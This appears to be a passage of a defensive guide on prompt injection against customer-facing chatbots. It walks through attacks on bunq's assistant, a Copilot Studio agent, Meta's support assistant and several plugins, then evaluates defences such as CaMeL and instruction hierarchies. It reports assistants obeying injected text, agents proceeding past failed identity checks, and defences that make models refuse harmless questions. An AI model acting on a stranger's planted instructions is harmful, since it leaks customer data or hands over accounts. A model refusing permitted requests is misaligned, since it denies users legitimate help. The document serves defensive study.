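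The prompts from the plugin study mostly support D'Angelo. Kaya and colleagues extracted prompts from 219 of the 300 live chatbots and found that 76% were harmless variations on a standard template. But they warn that some prompts contain operational details or private data, and that reading a prompt makes it easier to design an attack. Access to the airline's full policy helped CRAFT in the same way.

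Operators can't count on the system prompt staying secret. Four of the 17 plugins exposed it to visitors in plain text, without any attack. It is safer to write the prompt as if customers will read it and to keep anything damaging elsewhere. Passwords don't belong in the prompt. The limit on goodwill refunds can go in the payment software, which can enforce it without the model reading it.

### Repairing the design

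The simplest fix is to keep the history on the operator's server, or with the model provider, and accept only the new message from the browser. Kaya and colleagues also suggest signing each genuine message with a secret that never leaves the server.

Eurostar already had signatures, and verifying all of them would have exposed Donald's edits. But if a signature covers only a message's text, someone could still drop approved messages, rearrange them or insert messages from another conversation. To prevent this, the signature would also have to cover the conversation's identifier and the order of messages, which is one reason to prefer storing the history on the server.

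A genuine chat history can still contain an attack. Payload splitting was the most successful technique in Zhang's tests, and an attacker could spread the pieces over several messages. A filter that reads one message at a time is unlikely to catch this. The check should therefore cover everything the model reads, including retrieved documents and tool call results, although guard models can miss things in very long inputs.

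The operator's software should also treat the chatbot's replies as untrusted text, either displaying them as plain text or allowing only a few safe elements, such as links to the company's own help pages. It should generate the conversation identifiers itself and tie each one to a single visitor's session. Logging also matters, because none of the eight faulty plugins originally showed forged messages in the site owner's dashboard. An owner who looked there for signs of an attack would have found an ordinary conversation.

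After these repairs, the attacker can only type into the chat window, which sometimes works. In another of Kaya and colleagues' experiments, the attacker tried to make the chatbot post a malicious link in a company-wide staff channel. Typed messages succeeded in about 37% of attempts, and the stricter system prompts made no difference. The attack worked every time on all three Gemini models and the small Claude Haiku 3.5, but almost never on the OpenAI models. Rewriting the tool's instructions to limit it to a set channel and permitted topics cut success rates by 40–75% in repeat tests. The most popular plugin, which had moved its history to the server, still shipped with the weak tool instructions.

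## Indirect prompt injection: the bunq banking assistant

In April 2026 the security company Blue41 disclosed a flaw at bunq, a Dutch online bank with more than 20 million customers. An outsider could put text into another person's chat by sending that person two cents, whereas Ross Donald could change only his own chat with Eurostar's bot. Blue41 found the flaw while testing the AI assistant in the bank's app (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026, *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*).

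### The two-cent transfer

When a customer asks the assistant about recent transactions, the bank's software retrieves the payment records and adds them to the model's context. Each record includes a description that the sender writes. Blue41 transferred €0.02 with an instruction to the model in the description. When the recipient asked for recent transactions, the assistant displayed a fake request from the bank to log in again.

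In the PIAtlas notation, bunq wrote the system prompt s, the customer typed the question u, and the payment records were part of the data d. The bank's systems supplied the date and amount in these records, but a stranger wrote the description, and the model received all three together.

The customer did nothing wrong. They asked a routine question in the bank's own app, and people can't normally refuse an incoming transfer. The usual phishing advice, to ignore links in messages and open the bank's app instead, wouldn't have helped because the fake request was in the app. The assistant could also have mentioned real payments, which would have made the request more convincing.

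Many customers would probably have believed it. bunq's *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026) is a press release about the bank's own research, with the main finding in the title. The bank calls its assistant Finn and says that it handles around 97% of user support activity, according to CX Today's *How bunq’s Finn Evolved From AI Search to a Multilingual Financial Assistant*. (Blue41 doesn't name the assistant it tested.)

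The assistant already had guardrails. In Blue41's tests, a filter easily detected a crude injection but had trouble detecting one that resembled an ordinary payment description. The filter checked the description in isolation, but the text became harmful only when the model treated it as an instruction.

This was a controlled test, and Blue41 reports no theft and no customer who gave away a password. It also doesn't say how often the attack worked. Blue41 has a commercial interest in the story because it sells software that learns how an AI agent normally behaves and flags unusual behavior. An undated version of the report, which doesn't name bunq, ends with an invitation to book an introduction. Monitoring of this kind might well notice an unfamiliar link in a reply, but it would protect the customer only if it held the reply back.

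Blue41 and bunq discussed four changes: giving the model fewer untrusted payment fields, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in replies, and monitoring for unusual output. Blue41 says the two companies then confirmed that the fixes worked, but it does not say which of the four changes bunq adopted.

At least one other bank had a similar weakness. In July 2026, Positive Security reported in *Banking AI XSS* that payment references could help deliver a script through its own bank's chatbot into a customer's banking session. The unnamed bank fixed the fault within days. Eurostar's chat window handled HTML in the same unsafe way.

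### Public reviews and incoming email

Many company chatbots also read text that strangers can post for free. Of the 17 website plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied, 15 can crawl the operator's site to collect material for the chatbot, and their crawlers don't separate the company's text from text posted by visitors.

The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen online shops that used the most popular plugin. 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. When asked about particular complaints, the chatbots at 13 of those 36 shops gave details from the reviews. The true share of shops whose chatbots do this is probably higher than 13%, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several refused to discuss other customers.

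These figures measure exposure, not actual attacks. For the project's earlier poster, Landerer and colleagues looked at 28 sites whose plugins offered crawlers. They found one example of poisoned content and two more sites at risk, but they give no details.

A malicious review can affect every customer who asks about the product until somebody removes it. The site's owner may struggle to find it, because most of the plugins don't log the passages the chatbot retrieves.

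Kaya and colleagues measured the danger on a simulated water-bottle shop by planting a review that told the chatbot to search for a competitor's products, then having an innocent customer ask about a bottle. When the software labelled the review as a tool result, which carries little authority, the attack succeeded about 9% of the time across eleven models. When it appended the review to the system prompt, the attack succeeded about a third of the time. Seven of the 17 plugins give retrieved text the authority of a system message, so their developers could reduce the risk considerably just by labelling that text as a tool result.

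Strangers can reach an agent even more directly by email. In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making AI agents without writing code. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how the security firm Zenity built a simplified replica and attacked it. The replica read incoming email and could look up customers in a Salesforce database and send email. Zenity's testers emailed it instructions, and it replied with the full contents of an internal file and later with dozens of customer records. No employee would have had to open or click on anything.

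The replica held little data, and the test doesn't prove that McKinsey's own agent would have leaked any. But Microsoft rated the flaw critical, paid Zenity $8,000 and issued a fix in April 2025, two months after the report. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses a general suspicion of security researchers' reports but takes this one seriously because of Microsoft's response.

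From its own retests, Zenity Labs thinks the fix was mainly a classifier that blocks the reported attack, and it warns that other wordings can still succeed. A year later, CSO Online (2026) reported that another firm, Capsule Security, had inserted instructions into Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce through web forms.

*Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of Zenity's 2025 conference talk, says the firm found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. It also describes an email that made Google's Gemini show a malicious link to a user who had asked for a summary of their inbox, a phishing attack much like the one on bunq. Zenity advises letting only listed addresses trigger an agent. That suits an internal tool, but a public support inbox has to accept mail from strangers.

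### Marking untrusted text

The designs that follow limit what untrusted text can influence. The mildest marks the text so that the model can recognise it as data. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes several ways to do this, such as putting markers before and after the text or replacing every space in it with a special token. The developer then uses the system prompt to explain the marking and tell the model not to take instructions from marked text.

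Google tried a version that inserts a marker into emails at fixed intervals. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it mostly preserved summary quality but roughly doubled the number of tokens in the marked text. It worked mainly by splitting the attacker's wording into different tokens, and it would probably do badly against attacks in some languages. This suggests the model hadn't really learned to separate instructions from data.

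The plugin study also found that when retrieved text arrived under the tool label, wrapping it in tags cut the attack's success rate on OpenAI's models from about 9% to 1%. On Google's Gemini models, the rate rose from about 19% to 28%, but with only 90 runs in each condition, the increase may be due to chance.

Marking would add little overhead for bunq because payment descriptions are short. It might have stopped Blue41's wording, but the model would still process the description, and an attacker could try another wording for another two cents.

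### Withholding tools

A stricter approach is to assume that the model may obey the attacker and to limit what it can then do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

One way to apply this is to have the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text. The software then disables the rest. If a bank customer asks for recent transactions, the assistant needs only the tool that reads them. An injected instruction to send money would fail because the payment tool is disabled.

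This doesn't work as well when the task needs a powerful tool. If the customer asks the assistant to pay an electricity bill, the payment tool has to be available after the model has read the bill. The software can fix the sequence of actions in advance, which prevents an injection from adding a second payment. But text in the bill could still change the account number or amount of the original payment.

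Withholding tools would not have stopped the attack Blue41 demonstrated, because the assistant only had to write a false message. It could have stopped Zenity's attack, which required the agent to email an outsider. McKinsey's agent was meant to forward customers' requests to the right employee, so a mail tool limited to internal addresses might have been enough for that job.

The reply to the customer therefore needs limits too. The bank's software could remove every link that doesn't lead to the bank's own pages. That would block links to a fake login page, but not a message that asks the customer to call a fraudster's number.

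Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a simpler design, the action selector, in which the model translates the customer's request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. The bunq assistant would select "show recent transactions", and ordinary software would display the list. The attacker's description would appear in the list as an odd-looking payment reference, but the demonstrated attack would fail because the description would never reach the model.

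With this design, the assistant can't discuss what it has found. It couldn't work out which payments belonged to a holiday, for example, and it would turn away reasonable requests that the developers hadn't anticipated. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the design for a furniture shop's support bot, but they don't measure how much usefulness is lost. They also assume that the shop's bot doesn't retrieve product reviews. The plugin study shows that an operator has to check this assumption.

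### Separating planning from reading

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed a more flexible design with two models in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model with no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues turned this idea into a working system called CaMeL in 2025.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short computer program to carry out the request. For a question about recent payments, the program might look like this:

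```
records = get_transactions("last 30 days")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these payments", records)
show_customer(summary)
```

A special interpreter then runs the program and stores the payment records under the name `records`. The privileged model never sees the contents of those records. A malicious description can't add a line that sends money, because the program was complete before anything read the description.

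The interpreter also tracks where each value came from and can check it against a security policy before every tool call. For instance, a bank could forbid payments to an account number that came from an email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary sandboxing, which can allow or block email but can't detect whether a permitted email contains data that shouldn't be sent.

CaMeL protects the choice of actions better than the words in a reply. In the program above, the quarantined model reads the attacker's description and writes the summary. It could therefore include the fake login request in the summary, which the third line would display. A bank that used CaMeL without a policy on what the customer may see would still be vulnerable to Blue41's attack.

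Another pattern from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues closes this gap by restricting what the quarantined model can return. The software gives each payment to a separate copy of the model, which must answer with one category from a fixed list, such as "groceries" or "travel". Ordinary code rejects any other answer and adds up the payments in each category. An attacker could at most get their own two-cent payment put in the wrong category. The customer would get a reliable breakdown of spending but not a free-form summary.

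### The cost in usefulness

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which a lead agent delegates work to four specialists. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points.

Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to write the whole program before it sees any data, and sometimes the need for another step is clear only from the data. An ordinary agent would take that step. A bank customer who asks why a payment failed might run into this problem, because what to check next depends on the result of the first check.

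The researchers measured the benefit separately on a version of *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which agents do office, travel and banking tasks while reading text that contains attacks.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
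| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL may still be worth its loss of usefulness for an operator using GPT-5.5, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers in a large competition succeeded against every leading model tested. CaMeL protects the action sequence even when the model doesn't recognise an attack, which matters more for an assistant that can move money than for one that only answers questions.

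These tests used CaMeL without security policies, and strict policies reduce usefulness further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with policies switched on, CaMeL completed only 7 of AgentDojo's 21 workplace-messaging tasks. TypeGuard, a system with comparable policies, fell from 15 to 8 on the same tasks. By contrast, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes the loss of usefulness on AgentDojo as "modest" for FIDES, a related design that also tracks where data came from.

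Some of the loss is unavoidable, because legitimate tasks can require an agent to act on text written by a stranger. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to pay a bill saved as a text file. Whoever wrote the bill chose the account number, so a policy against paying accounts named in untrusted text would block the payment the customer wants.

A bank can ask the customer to confirm a payment, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and a model under an attacker's influence could describe the payment misleadingly. A bank can reduce that risk by having its payment software, not the model, display the recipient and amount. The software also has to check that the customer is authorised to make the payment.

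The few attacks that got past CaMeL in the table all exploited the handover between agents. One agent correctly treated a piece of text as data, but then included it in a request to another agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. A bank's system could have the same fault if its main assistant pasted a payment description into a request to a separate payments agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the fault by sending instructions and data through separate channels and having the interpreter enforce the separation. None of the benchmark's attacks then succeeded, but the change lowered usefulness on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

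## Account takeover through Meta's support assistant

In spring 2026, criminals took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant. They asked it to send password resets for other people's accounts to email addresses they controlled, and it did. As many as 20,225 people may have lost control of their accounts. Blue41's attack on bunq, by contrast, was a test, and no customer lost money.

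### A tool for people who are locked out

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had a reputation for offering little human help to people who lost their accounts. Meta announced a test of an AI support assistant on Facebook in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). An update in March 2026 widened the release and listed tasks the assistant could carry out itself, including password resets. Meta had also begun offering it to people who couldn't log in to either service, starting with some cases in the US and Canada.

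People who can't log in are the hardest customers to serve safely. Unlike logged-in users, they haven't given the app any proof of identity, and someone trying to steal an account will give the same explanation as its owner.

Meta explained what went wrong in letters to state attorneys general. Its letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), calls the tool High Touch Support. A locked-out user could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the address they gave differed from the one on the account. It failed to do this, so a stranger could receive a working link to somebody else's account.

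Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, described a video of hackers demonstrating the method. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address as part of the reset. Receiving the code proves only that the person can read mail at that address, not that the address has anything to do with the account.

### Who lost their accounts

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the start of the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, 44 days later. It gives the total as 20,225 people, including 30 in Maine. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta says it counted 37 users there whose passwords had changed through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta calls the 37 an upper bound because some may have been real owners recovering their accounts. SecurityWeek applies the same explanation to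 the total.

The New York Times reported a higher figure of roughly 34,000 affected accounts, in a story The Star reprinted as *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026). The number came from internal Meta documents, according to GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*. The two figures may count different things. For example, Meta's excludes accounts with two-factor authentication, even if an attacker changed the password.

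The hijacked accounts reportedly included those of the cosmetics chain Sephora, a senior US Space Force official and the Obama White House, whose account had been dormant since 2017. Meta confirmed that the Obama account was hacked but disputed that the hacker used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The thieves also wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. Krebs on Security reports that the stolen ones were allegedly worth more than half a million dollars.

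The attack did not bypass two-factor authentication, although some early reports, including The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, said it did. Meta's letter contradicts this claim, and the hackers admitted that the method failed on accounts with that protection. A reset replaces the password, but an account with two-factor authentication also requires something else at login, such as a code from the owner's phone, which the attacker did not have.

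This protection would disappear if a support bot could also replace the phone number or switch off the second factor for a stranger. Meta's undated product page lists changing contact information among the assistant's tasks, so operators of similar products should check what each such task requires of the user.

### Meta's response

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attack and cancelled the reset links the faulty code had produced. It also required a security check before anyone could use the affected accounts. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

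On 1 June a Meta spokesman said the problem was fixed. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the hackers' Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web. These reports are fairly weak evidence that the flaw was still open, because some victims may have been late to notice an earlier theft, and people selling stolen accounts have a reason to exaggerate.

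It isn't clear whether the tool has returned. The product page still advertises password resets and help for logged-out users, but the text may predate the shutdown. It's also unclear whether anyone has sued over the flaw. In a different case, the plaintiffs allege that Meta failed to help Facebook users recover hacked accounts, and a US judge indicated in July 2026 that the case would probably go forward (Yuan, 2026, *Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward*).

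### Tricked chatbot or ordinary bug?

Krebs on Security wrote that the hackers had tricked the bot. Experts quoted in Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* called the attack prompt injection. In its letter, Meta insists that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thinks the case "hardly even qualifies" as an injection, but he blames Meta for connecting a support bot to such a powerful function.

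404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* published the request on 1 June. It is a short, polite message that a real customer might send, and it doesn't try to override the operator's instructions, as a direct injection usually would. If Meta's system prompt told the model to use only the address on file, the model broke a rule. If the prompt left that check to other software, the model passed on a request that the software should have refused. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the prompt.

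Meta's explanation, that an ordinary bug was to blame, is probably right but incomplete. Its letter is a formal statement to a law enforcement official and is more specific than the press accounts, which relied heavily on the hackers' videos. A video of a chat can't show what the code behind it was supposed to check. Meta does have an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, since a bug sounds easier to fix than an AI that can be tricked, and the company was cutting thousands of jobs while pledging up to $145 billion for AI infrastructure.

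It is still a poor defence of the design. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". That criticism applies whether the control was missing from the prompt or from the code.

The hackers' video shows the assistant linking a new address to the account before the reset, but Meta's letter describes a link sent to an address that wasn't on the account. If the assistant did add the address first, comparing addresses at the reset stage wouldn't help, because the thief's address would already be on file. Adding an address therefore needs a check at least as strict as the one for resetting a password.

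### The confused deputy

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable code. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user without permission to change the billing records named the billing file as the destination for some of the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

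The user only had to supply a file name, which users were supposed to do, and no persuasion was involved. The system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that file, without checking whether the user did.

Meta's assistant was in the same position. It could start a reset for an account that the person in the chat had no right to access, and the system acted on the assistant's authority without checking the person's. The disagreement about prompt injection therefore matters less than it first appears, because an attacker can misuse a deputy with a plain request if nothing checks the requester's rights.

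This also limits what better training can achieve. A model that resists every manipulative message may still help a thief who politely claims to own an account, since an honest owner would write the same thing.

### One reset request, handled in two ways

Suppose an operator gives its chatbot a tool that takes an account name and an email address and sends a reset link for that account to that address. In the system prompt, the operator instructs the model to make sure that the customer owns the account before using the tool.

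A thief claims to own the account, says they have lost access to their old inbox and asks for the link to be sent to a new address. The model has only this message as evidence. It can ask for a date of birth or details of old posts, but a thief may be able to find the answers. Once the model accepts the claim, it writes the tool call, and the software sends the link because the chatbot's credentials cover every account.

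The model may well refuse most takeover attempts, but even if it refused 99% of them, an attacker who tried 2,000 accounts would take over about 20.

Now suppose the thief sends the same message and convinces the model completely, but the tool contains its own check:

```
def request_reset(account, email):
    if email in addresses_on_file(account):
        send_reset_link(account, email)
    return "If the details match, we have sent a link."
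```

The model writes the same tool call as before. The software looks up the account, doesn't find the thief's address and sends nothing. No wording in the chat can change this, because the software checks the address outside the model, against the operator's own records. The chatbot gives the same reply whether or not the address matches, so the thief can't use it to find out which address belongs to an account.

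A still safer tool would accept only the account name and look up the address itself. The model could then not supply a wrong address, and the programmer would not need to add a check comparing the supplied address with the one on file.

The software must block the action, not just return a warning to the model. In the retail tests by Nakash and colleagues, some agents continued even after a tool reported that the customer had failed the identity check.

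The strict version also turns away an owner who has lost access to the old inbox, and that person needs another way to prove ownership. Meta's 2025 announcement mentions recognising a user's usual device and checking an optional selfie video. The operator's software could run such a check and record the result for that one account, while the model only explains the steps. The software could also warn the old address and wait a day or two before making the change, which would give the real owner time to object. Meta advertised answers in under five seconds, but a change of ownership details should not be rushed.

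Handing these cases to human staff doesn't remove the need for the check. The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the requester's identity, but Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that people also trick human support staff into giving them access. The same code should restrict both human staff and the chatbot.

### No more authority than the user

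A chatbot should have no more authority than the verified user it serves. This design rule applies an old security principle called least privilege, under which each program gets only the permissions it needs for its job.

The software should make tool calls with the customer's own login session, not with a master credential that belongs to the chatbot. If a logged-in customer then asks to change someone else's account, the request fails as it would in the ordinary app. A visitor who hasn't logged in can do little more than ask for a reset link to be sent to the address on file, which anyone can usually do through a "forgot password" form.

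Refunds don't fit the rule as well, because customers can't pay themselves from the company's account. The chatbot should only submit a claim. The payment software can then check that the order belongs to this customer, that the deadline hasn't passed and that the amount is within the limit, and pay on the company's authority. Software can't easily check some other conditions, such as whether a kettle arrived cracked. For claims like that, the operator can cap the amount the chatbot may approve and send larger claims to a person.

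The rule also offers little protection when an attacker's text reaches a chatbot working for the victim, as at bunq. The attacker may want to use the victim's own authority, so the operator still has to isolate untrusted text.

Finally, code that the model can't override can still be wrong. By Meta's account, ordinary software was supposed to check the address, but it was faulty. A routine test that requested a reset with the wrong address should have exposed the bug before launch. After launch, Meta could have set an alert for any reset link sent to an address that wasn't on the account. This would not have required AI or analysis of the conversation, and it could have revealed the problem well before the 44 days were up.

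## Why prompt injection is expected: the UK cyber security centre's position

Meta could repair its address check because the check was ordinary code. Prompt injection may have no comparable repair, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on digital security. David C, one of its technical directors, made the argument on 8 December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Many experienced web developers assumed prompt injection was much like SQL injection, the database attack it was named after. David C calls this comparison dangerous because SQL injection has a reliable fix, and developers may expect prompt injection to have one too.

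### What a database can enforce

Suppose a customer called O'Brien looks up an order on the kettle shop's website. A carelessly written site pastes the surname straight into a database command:

```
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

The database treats the apostrophe in O'Brien as the end of the surname, tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command, and reports an error. This does no harm, but an attacker could use the same flaw to add their own command.

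The fix is a parameterised query, which leaves a placeholder where the surname belongs:

```
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
```

The site sends the surname separately from the command. The database has already interpreted the command, so it only compares the surname with its records, and no surname can change what the command does.

Now suppose the shop's software asks a language model to summarise a product review in English, and the review ends with a request to write in French. A person would see that the request is just part of the review. The model receives the instruction and the review as one sequence of tokens, and to write each word it estimates

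Pr(next token | all tokens so far)

The reviewer's words have to enter the same calculation as the operator's, because a summary that didn't depend on the review would be useless. The shop wants the review to affect the summary's content but not its language. The calculation doesn't separate these two kinds of influence because, as David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

Developers can at least mark where the review begins and ends, as spotlighting does. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a design that also adds a signal to each token's internal representation, showing whether it came from the system prompt, the user or a data source. Such marks can give the model accurate information about who wrote what, but the model has only learned from examples how to respond to them, whereas a database's code prevents it from running a parameter as a command.

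### The instruction hierarchy

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an explicit order of authority, which they called the instruction hierarchy. The system message ranked first, then the user's message, then the results of tool calls. OpenAI later added a level for developers between the system and the user, so an operator's rules rank below OpenAI's own and above the customer's requests.

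Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI project, state the rule precisely. The instructions at each level define a set of acceptable replies, Cᵢ. The model starts with the set of all possible replies, B₀, and works down from the highest level:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any reply in common

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

If the operator requires English and the customer wants a one-sentence answer, the model can satisfy both with one English sentence. If the customer wants French, the two instructions conflict, and the model should ignore the customer's request.

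The rule only helps when two instructions conflict. If the policy allows late refunds with a manager's approval, a customer who falsely claims to have that approval isn't contradicting the policy. The hierarchy doesn't help the model determine whether the claim is true. This fits the earlier retail tests, in which newer agents seemed to fail because they accepted a reason why the policy didn't apply.

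Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the hierarchy by trial and error. Each exercise combined a simple high-priority instruction, such as including a certain word in every reply, with a short program that checked whether the reply obeyed it. A second model wrote a low-priority message designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, tested it and revised it. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward for each reply that passed the check. Because the attacking model always targeted the latest version of GPT-5-Mini, the attacks got harder as training went on.

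Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The simple exercises also helped against a different kind of attack, raising the score on OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection from 44% to 100%, although that test used a fixed set of attacks. The trained model became slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

### How well models obey

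Tests from 2026 show very large differences in how models handle conflicting instructions. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, ran 2,323 conflicts five times each on 32 model configurations. In some conflicts the user asked for something the system prompt forbade, and in others a tool result contained an instruction the user hadn't given. The table shows how often some of the models followed the higher-ranking instruction.

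| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

An operator can't use a model's resistance to users to predict its resistance to misleading documents. Grok 4.20 resists users about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 does, but it is much easier to mislead through a document.

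Injections like the French review are hard for models to resist. When text in a tool result was meant to change the language of the reply, the models resisted only 45.9% of the time on average, compared with 94.0% when the injected text asked them to close other customers' support tickets. A model that refuses a harmful action may therefore still let a stranger's text shape its answer, as happened at bunq.

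The models also complied with a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a ban on one particular tool. An operator who wants no tool calls should remove the tools rather than rely on an instruction in the system prompt.

Better wording helps some models. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, average compliance when users made such attempts rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. A detailed warning about tool results raised Grok 4.20's compliance from 31.0% to 88.9%, while a brief one left Qwen 3 235B at about 5%. In IHEval, a 2025 benchmark cited in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, stating the hierarchy in the prompt made little difference. The newer models may have had more training on such conflicts, which would make them more responsive to the wording.

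Two other studies suggest that models haven't learned a general rule for ranking instructions by authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on many levels of authority, and the best model was right only 42.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. Few shops need that many levels, and some of the test questions may be faulty, since the paper puts the attainable score at around 80% or more. Still, a model that had learned the general rule should be able to apply it to more levels.

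*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with conflicting instructions about format and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others it made no difference which instruction was labelled as which. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, usually followed the user. Its internal activity predicted which instruction it would follow, and adjusting that activity raised its obedience to the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. The experiment covered only four conflicts, but at least in this model, the system prompt's authority was a matter of degree.

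### Harmless requests that look like attacks

Training can also teach a model the wrong lesson. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) examines two published defences, StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model on examples of attacks and harmless prompts. The researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the model refused to answer the second.

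Llama 3 refused the second general-knowledge question 4% of the time without a defence and 90% of the time with StruQ, even though with StruQ it refused the first question only 6% of the time. Correct answers to the second question fell from 62% to 5%. SecAlign had a similar effect on another model, Mistral, raising refusals of the second question from 2.3% to 89.6%. The effect was weaker in other combinations, such as Llama 3 with SecAlign, which refused 34% of the time.

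Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where attacks usually came late in the prompt. A model could score well by refusing whatever came late, without learning what makes an instruction illegitimate. A chatbot with this fault might answer a customer's question about a delivery but refuse a question about a refund later in the same message.

Some separate filters reacted to individual words. Lakera Guard blocked 58.5% of harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. ProtectAI's filter blocked 53.9% and 13.8%, respectively. These gaps exaggerate the effect of the words because the two sets contained different prompts. With those words removed from the first set, Lakera Guard still blocked 47.7% and ProtectAI's filter 23.8%.

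The trained models in this study are small and old. A company can also train against the problem. Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that looked forbidden in their training and counted every refusal as a failure. When they left those requests out, the model's helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

Attackers can also learn which cues a defence relies on and avoid them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who adapted their methods got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

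### Falling success rates

The best evidence against pessimism about prompt injection comes from recent system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. Anthropic's are the most detailed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a late 2025 test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that by May 2026 the rate was 5.5% after fifteen attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, and in July it was 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. The 2025 test may have used different attacks, so the first drop is less certain than the second.

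Attacks on Anthropic's browser agent, which reads web pages and acts on them, failed in all 129 test scenarios with Opus 5. That is an impressive result, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out rare successful attacks. If they were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

Some of the protection comes from software around the model. VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attack attempts on the browser agent succeeded with Opus 4.8 alone, and 0.5% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. An operator who builds a chatbot on the same model may not get those safeguards.

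Comparisons between companies are difficult. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, covers only known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services such as email. A model can do well against known attacks and still fail against new ones.

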